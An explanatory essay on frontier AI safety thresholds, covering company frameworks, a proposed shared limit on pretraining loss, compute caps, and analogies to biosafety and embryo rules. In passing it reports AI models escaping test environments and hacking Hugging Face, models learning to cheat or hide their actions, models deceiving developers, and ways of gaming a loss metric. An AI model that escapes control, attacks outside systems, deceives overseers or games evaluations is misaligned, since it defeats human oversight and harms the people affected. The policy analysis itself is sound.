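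It had to do so sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that early tests of Astra, a model still in development, could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

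This followed July's hack of Hugging Face by two other OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the two events led the company to stop one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and to put its largest planned run on hold. It estimates that the new monitoring took about a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitored. The threshold therefore contributed to considerable delays and extra computing, though the hack makes it hard to know how much OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

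The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High for cyberattack, so the models that hacked Hugging Face had probably not triggered that requirement. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

The Critical threshold delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyberattack, High for biology and High for self-improvement. This is consistent with the 2025 framework, under which a Critical rating triggers safeguards rather than a ban. But someone who knew only the level's name might have expected a model that reached it to remain unreleased.

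### Google DeepMind's versions

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. The second version, in February 2025, added measures against deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Deceptive alignment means a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. In September 2025 the company narrowed its definitions, saying this would identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside its critical capability levels.

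The outside review of that last version welcomed the tracked levels and a stronger security standard. But it called the new governance section thin and criticised the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Two of the three companies have made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. Fortune reported that under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic has different conditions, which apply to models that cross its threshold for automated research.

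| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay, though it says it may |

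The third situation seems the most likely, given how closely the leading companies compete. Anthropic would also need good evidence about its rivals' unreleased models before either promise applied, and it admits that it will often have to guess.

A conditional commitment is better than none if several companies make the same one, since each can then slow down without falling behind. OpenAI's condition has a worse effect because, if every company may release a dangerous model once another has, the least careful company decides for all of them. Both conditions are hard for outsiders to check, because someone has to judge whether two models are similar or whether a lead is significant.

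### Who checks the developer

Like a biologist who classifies their own experiments, an AI developer makes the first and usually the final judgement about its own model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need approval from the board and a supervisory trust only if they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when the company has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the report is heavily redacted. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below that threshold, the review that might have corrected the mistake could therefore be skipped, unless the trust asks for one.

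OpenAI's decisions begin with a group of its leaders, but the company also invites outsiders to test models before release. AISI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, contributed to the report on GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers have to work quickly. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was long enough to find and fix the problem with refusals, but far too short for a laboratory trial.

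In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). A month later the company named six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

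Unlike someone who has only the finished model, these evaluators can see how a company reached its conclusion, including how much effort it put into a test. But bank examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR has no power to stop a release, though it can embarrass the company.

The EU can do more, since the Commission can examine a model itself and restrict its sale. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to document adversarial tests, among other duties. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet these duties, but they still write their own frameworks.

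### The American pre-release framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

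OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 also suggests that companies have limited freedom to refuse government requests. OpenAI showed the government what the models could do before launch and, at the government's request, first released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had rated the models High for cyberattack and biology based on its own tests, but did not say whether those ratings had prompted the request.

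Nobody outside the government can tell what would block a model's release. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below them, and some details of weapons-related tests should stay secret in any case. But the government could publish the abilities it tests for without publishing the test questions, as the companies do. Until it does, a developer cannot know in advance whether it will be allowed to release a model, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

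## Could a shared limit on pretraining loss hold?

AI developers word their capability thresholds differently, and each decides for itself whether its models have crossed them. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that rival companies would share, based partly on pretraining loss, a single number that measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Pachocki did not set the first limit, and people inside and outside the leading companies have argued about the idea since.

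### How to calculate pretraining loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The tester does this for every token in a text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss log-perplexity.

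If a model gives the right word a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 once and 0.1 the next time also averages one half, but its loss is 1.20 and its perplexity is 3.3.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this number tracks the main source of progress in AI. A good predictor is a good compressor, because a program can store a text in fewer bits if it can guess most of what comes next. He thinks that techniques for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to compress a very large body of data. For instance, a model can predict the next line of a computer program much better if it can work out what the program does.

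### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

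Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them must therefore have come from training after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, since newer models have trained on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small.

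Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of auditing models to work less well by then. He wants developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then commit to further limits.

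At the recent rate, loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, so the choice between those two numbers matters much less than how long it takes to reach the milestone. The milestone is also the vaguest part of the proposal. Under Pachocki's limit, the ban would start at a bright line that anyone can check, but lifting it would depend on a standard, because somebody would have to judge whether a new way of monitoring models is good enough.

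### Four weaknesses that Pachocki named

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the problems that Pachocki raised himself:

- It is difficult to compare one developer's loss with another's.
- A given loss does not correspond to any particular ability that testers could look for.
- Loss does not reflect improvements made after pretraining.
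- Nobody knows the floor, which is the lowest loss any model could reach on a given text.

Losses are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. One model treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits the word in two and gives each part a probability of one half, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any unadjusted limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard and that they were not making a specific proposal. They were right about the arithmetic, since a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

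The floor is a harder problem, because developers choosing a limit would not know where it is. Some text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of name for a variable, so loss can never reach zero. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if it is 0.30.

### The essay of 30 November

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called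 perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They gave no figure for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They want shared rules because a cautious company can fall behind. In September an AI agent escaped its training environment at OpenAI. In response, the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models, which Altman and Brockman say set it back against its competitors, as Constantin reports. A shared limit would spread that burden among the companies that kept to it. But a company cannot easily tell whether its rivals are keeping to a limit on models they have not released.

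### Progress that loss does not capture

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve with a critique of the proposal. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and oaoage give the figures behind this objection. These figures combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index.

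| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, though, and might have scored much higher with the later training that o3 received. Kaplan himself says that loss tends to give a "lower bound" on capabilities. A limit would therefore restrict the models that companies can build on, but could not guarantee that the finished models stayed below a given level of ability.

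Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. It uses the loss and release date of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on Epoch's index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, progress under a limit on loss would continue at about half its usual pace, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent.

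Ivanov is unsure that a shared limit on pretraining loss would hold. Progress could be faster under a limit, because companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It could also be slower, because some developers train open models on the outputs of stronger closed models, and a limit would hold those closed models back.

Kaplan also objects that the shift towards reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than better pretraining. A model rewarded for results can learn to cheat on a task or hide what it is doing. Faisal says the likely outcome is smaller pretrained models with more training afterwards. A pause meant to give companies time to improve monitoring might then lead them to produce models that are harder to monitor.

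### Making a model look worse

Companies normally want a low loss, so they have had no reason to make it look high. A limit would give them one, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. Kaplan objects that a company can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a company builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite.

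A company could do something similar less obviously. Suppose the limit forbids a loss below 0.70, the company's model has a loss of 0.65, and 1 per cent of the tokens in the test are of a kind the model rarely needs. If the company trains the model to give those tokens a probability about 500 million times lower, the loss rises by 0.20 to 0.85. The model now appears to be well within the limit and is about as useful as before.

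Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and could retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had suppressed. Honest changes would be a bigger problem, because a company might have good technical reasons to divide text differently or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could change the loss. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but still thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate.

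### Advances that pile up behind the limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover analysed the proposal for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They considered a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded on 2 December that it would help, but that other ways of slowing down would be better.

Besides gaming, they worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies could not fully use. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same concern. If a limit held for a year and research continued at its recent pace, the first model trained afterwards could have a loss 0.156 lower than the last model trained under the limit. That would be a year's progress in one step, with no intermediate models on which to test new monitors. Somebody might also steal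 the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement.

Larsen and colleagues answer that this build-up does more harm than good only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. Companies might also keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. Lifting it by 0.02 at a time, for example, would give researchers intermediate models to study. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rules. They see the limit's failure to cover later training as a reason to add other limits. They also think establishing any standard is probably worth the risk that a weak one crowds out something better.

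They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that later training alone could produce an AI researcher better than any human. If they are right, a limit on loss would not prevent the development they most want to delay, and the main reason to adopt it would be that companies could add stronger limits later. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

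### What an outside checker would need

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared test set fairly easily. The third party could follow Ivanov's analysis, which used web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' training data ended. Its results on the three mixtures agreed closely. The test set would have to stay secret, since a company that had seen it would know which tokens to suppress.

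Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7 applies only to OpenAI's code, so somebody would have to recalculate it for the new test set. A perplexity of 2 is the sort of round number negotiators tend to settle on, but the same model can score 2 on one text and 3 on another.

Pachocki did not name an adjudicator, and Larsen and colleagues support the limit only if it has a reasonable one. The adjudicator would need access to models straight after pretraining, which companies seldom release, and to models they use only internally. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An adjudicator of a loss limit could reveal much less, since it would only have to announce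 whether a company's models were within the limit. The public would still have to trust that the company had shown the adjudicator every model.

### Limiting computing instead

To be sure of finding every model, an adjudicator would need to know what a company does with all its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, classify it by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Companies would then move computing from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. In their example, a company begins by using 64 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

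A cap set as a share of a company's computing loosens as the company buys more chips. If its total computing grew fourfold in a year, 15 per cent of the new total would equal 60 per cent of the old one, nearly as much as it had used for this research before the cap.

Capping the size of each training run would be simpler, but the cap weakens as companies learn to train more capable models with less computing. A limit on loss avoids this problem because more efficient pretraining still lowers the loss. The advantage of reallocating computing is that it slows reinforcement learning and the search for new methods as well as pretraining.

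Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a delay instead. According to Faisal, companies would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The approaches differ in the judgement they require and in what they allow to build up.

| What the rule limits | What somebody has to judge | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Whether a company has distorted the measurement | Training methods it cannot fully use |
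| Share of computing for capabilities research | Whether a job makes AI more capable | Chips it could switch back to research |
| Use of a new model in AI research | When training ended and which models advance the frontier | Models more capable than those in use |

Classifying jobs is probably the hardest of these. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities research, and would include any work that advances both safety and capabilities. A company's staff could argue about thousands of jobs a day, whereas an adjudicator of a loss limit would examine only a few large models.

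Kaplan would rather track how capable models are after all their training, whether they can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, but each is harder to measure than loss. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures. Other companies could do the same before anyone agrees on a limit, since verified records would help enforce any of the rules in the table.

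## How far do the biological cases carry over to AI?

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels, which it said were "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

A biosafety level is a set of precautions covering working practices, safety equipment and laboratory design. The American levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the CDC and NIH publish to protect laboratory workers. The manual is advisory, although some agencies base their rules on it. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023) describes the four levels, shown here next to Anthropic's original ones.

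| Level | Biosafety: organisms it suits | AI Safety Level in 2023: models it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not make healthy adults ill | Obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Pose a moderate risk and do not spread through the air | Showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2 |
| 3 | Can spread through the air and may kill | Substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided |
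| 4 | Can spread through the air and threaten life, with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Not yet defined |

Anthropic left its level 4 undefined because nobody had built such a model. It acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, and compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it. According to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, laboratories should handle an unfamiliar close relative of a level 4 pathogen at level 4 until they have enough data to justify a lower level. An AI developer could similarly give each new model at least the safeguards of the one before. But the developer would still have to work out which extra safeguards a much more capable model needs.

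The original AI levels also were not tied to particular tasks, as biosafety levels are. According to the trade publication Lab Manager, a biosafety level comes from a risk assessment of the work, so the same organism may need different precautions depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. Anthropic applied its levels to whole models, which customers use for many kinds of tasks. In 2024 it redefined the levels as groups of safeguards and allowed different protections for trusted users, which is closer to biological practice.

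Biosafety levels are designed for containment, whereas an AI company makes money by letting people use its models. Anthropic therefore needed one set of measures for storing a model and another for giving people access to it, and biosafety offers little guidance on the second. Anthropic also warned that meeting the higher of its safety levels might require research breakthroughs. It now uses those levels only to describe safeguards for existing models, where it knows most about the danger and the precautions.

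### Five points of comparison

| | 14-day embryo limit | US pathogen rules | AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before technique reached the line | 32 years | None, because the listed agents already existed | Less than 3 years for 10^26 operations |
| Can an outsider observe a crossing? | Yes, from laboratory records | Usually for a listed agent, often not for an experiment | Only with access to the company's records or models |
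| Is there a licensing body? | Yes, for every project | Yes for listed agents; funders decide about experiments | No formal one |
| What does a competitor gain by crossing? | A scientific discovery | A discovery or, for a government, possibly a weapon | Customers and a better tool for AI research |
| What does the line guard against? | A moral wrong | Accidents and misuse | Accidents and misuse, including by the AI itself |

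The 14-day limit on embryo research had more time to become established than the AI compute threshold. For the 32 years between the Warnock report and the culture experiments of 2016, nobody could gain anything by crossing the limit. In that time, Parliament set up a regulator and many other countries adopted the same limit. By public estimates, two AI models had passed 10^26 operations within 18 months of the American order that set that threshold. About three years after the order, Anthropic disclosed that models could reach the frontier with fewer operations.

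Slow revision is therefore a much bigger problem for AI. The select-agent review that began in 2020 took four years and ten months. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year over that period, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take less than 2 × 10^22 at the end. But people learn sooner in AI whether a rule works. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, whereas nobody knew until 2016 whether scientists would obey the embryo limit once they could break it.

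Warnock defended the 14-day limit by saying that "everyone can keep and examine records", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). The public can see neither an embryo in a locked incubator nor a training run in a data centre, but inspectors can check the embryo's age because the law lets them into the laboratory. Governments could give inspectors similar access to computing records, so compute thresholds are more like the embryo limit than they seem.

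AI capability thresholds are harder to check than limits on embryo research, because no record can show for certain what a model can do. An embryo also stays in its dish, and destroying it ends the experiment, whereas a stolen copy of a model can keep running after the developer deletes the original.

In Britain, embryo research without a licence is a crime, so the regulator has a list of every laboratory it needs to inspect. An AI regulator without a licensing system has to rely on companies to report that they have crossed a threshold, or find those companies itself. American oversight of dangerous experiments has a similar weakness. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which proposes controls on data for training biological AI models, notes that many earlier rules bound only people with government grants. The leading AI companies pay for their own training runs, so conditions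 on research grants would hardly affect them. The paper calls complete self-regulation "likely inappropriate" for AI trained on pathogen data.

A scientist who grew an embryo to day 15 could publish a remarkable paper, if a journal would accept it, whereas an AI company that crosses a threshold may win customers and use the new model to develop the next one. Laboratory workers also have a personal reason to follow biosafety rules, as stepanlos points out, because they could catch the disease. AI company staff are in much less immediate danger from their models.

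Biological rules have held less well when breaking them offered a large advantage. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The embryo limit's good record is therefore weak evidence about how AI companies would behave under a ban that made them give up their lead.

Some people think it is wrong to experiment on a 15-day embryo even if the experiment has no further consequences, and their objection still applies when culture methods improve. By contrast, nobody thinks an arithmetic operation is wrong in itself, so a compute threshold is useful only as long as it helps to identify dangerous models.

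Accidents and misuse also call for different precautions. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policy on AI in biology has concentrated on people who deliberately cause harm and should pay more attention to accidents. The same is true of AI more widely. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, filters on customers' requests could not have stopped them, but better containment, which is biosafety's main concern, might have.

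### Which AI threshold does each case resemble?

The 14-day limit most resembles the proposed limit on pretraining loss. Each bans work beyond a number until people agree on what should come next. But an AI company can make its loss look higher by changing the test or the training, whereas the number of days since fertilisation does not depend on how a scientist measures it. Embryologists also got legal permission for everything they could already do, while AI companies would be giving up something they were about to do in return only for their rivals' promise to do the same.

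Of the biological cases, the select-agent list is closest to the compute thresholds, because both leave the work legal but trigger duties such as notification, security and incident reporting. But officials list a pathogen because they know it is dangerous, while they use compute to identify models whose dangers are still unknown. The European Commission's power to designate an individual model is more like listing a pathogen.

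Capability thresholds resemble the categories of dangerous experiments. Both describe feared effects directly, and the people who want to do the work usually judge first whether it crosses the line. AI developers have one advantage, because they can test a finished model before releasing it, while a virologist may find out whether a change makes a virus more transmissible only by creating that virus. The advantage disappears if a model can do serious harm during training.

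### Arguments over the comparison

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, draws a lesson for AI from embryo research. She argues that the clear rules that followed the Warnock report encouraged investment in British life sciences. This is a good answer to people who assume that any regulation holds back innovation, but it is unclear how much credit the 14-day limit deserves. The United States also developed a large fertility industry, without a federal limit on embryo research.

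The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists tools from fields such as biosafety and nuclear safety that could apply to general-purpose AI, including inspections, standardised records, safety margins and several independent layers of defence. It also mentions nuclear regulators' numerical risk thresholds. Inspections are easier to carry over to AI than a particular threshold, because they can be useful even if the dangers are very different.

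David Manheim argues against the comparison in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. A pathogen attacks the body, which changes little and which scientists have studied for centuries. AI could do harm through computer networks, financial systems, politics or infrastructure, and nobody fully understands how these might fail. Biology also has established treaties, reporting systems and safety standards, which he thought AI lacked. He accepts that comparisons can still help people who keep these differences in mind.

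Manheim's point about standards is weaker now that California and the EU require some AI companies to report serious incidents. His point about the range of possible harms is still strong. A list of dangerous abilities is more likely to miss something important than a list of dangerous pathogens is.

The objection is weakest where AI might help someone make a biological weapon, because AI thresholds and pathogen rules then guard against the same attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends combining safeguards on models with checks on customers and on orders for synthetic DNA. It cites a study in which 74 per cent of 130 interviewees from research, industry and government wanted clearer standards for governing AI in biology.

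### Setting an acceptable level of risk

Nuclear regulators start instead with how much risk society will accept. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), American regulators require the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that people face. Designers must also show that they expect serious damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one such accident a century. The paper argues that AI developers should likewise have to show that their risks are below an agreed level, rather than regulators having to prove that they are above it.

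In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds, which combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, from capability thresholds, which describe only what a model can do. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, so they recommend using an acceptable level of risk to help set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on those.

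Suppose, with invented figures, that a government accepts a 1 per cent chance each year of a successful AI-assisted attack and expects 20 people a year to attempt one. It could then allow a model to give each of them at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If it expected only two people to try, the limit would be 1 in 200. Nobody knows how many would try, so a precise threshold could depend on little more than a guess, though writing the guess down at least lets other people challenge it.

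AI developers have been reluctant to state in numbers how much risk they consider acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that none had explicitly done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of zero on whether it expressed its risk tolerance in numbers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds researchers fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear safety regulation, although the inner workings of AI models are much harder to understand than those of reactors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that supporters of rapid AI development have lowered the standard of safety by replacing the question "How safe is safe enough?" with the logic of an arms race. A numerical limit would make it easier to see when the standard was lowered, but a government that believed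 it was in an arms race could still change the number.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea behind company safety frameworks, describes a simpler approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Companies' capability thresholds are based on if-then commitments, which include a delay if the safeguards are not ready. In his main example, the dangerous capability is giving a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent.

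If 20 such people a year each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one would succeed in 88 per cent of years. A threshold that seems cautious for one attacker can therefore allow a very high total risk. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin by adding safeguards when tests show that a model is getting close to the threshold, but the right margin also depends on how many people are likely to try.

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments could appeal both to people who expected dangerous AI soon and to people who doubted it would ever come, since the doubters would expect the commitments to require little more than testing. The 14-day limit offered scientists a similar bargain. Karnofsky also warned that voluntary promises would probably not be enough, and said companies should eventually face regulation.

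By February 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and had led the rewrite that removed its promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called it a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". He had expected a company to cross it early enough to avoid imposing serious risks but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Instead, Anthropic's test results stayed ambiguous for months. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because crossing them would have required a costly pause. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

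GovAI was initially negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favourably, partly because it doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The original promise also had an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic widened in 2024 to cover competitors that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

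*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should keep the promises they would have made a few years earlier. It suggests that in 2020 people might have agreed to pause if AI showed signs of deceiving its developers or only pretending to share their aims. It says models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause. But nobody made that promise, and it is easy to choose a trigger after the event. Embryologists could not have had the same argument in 2016, because Parliament had written the 14-day limit into law 26 years before anyone could reach it.
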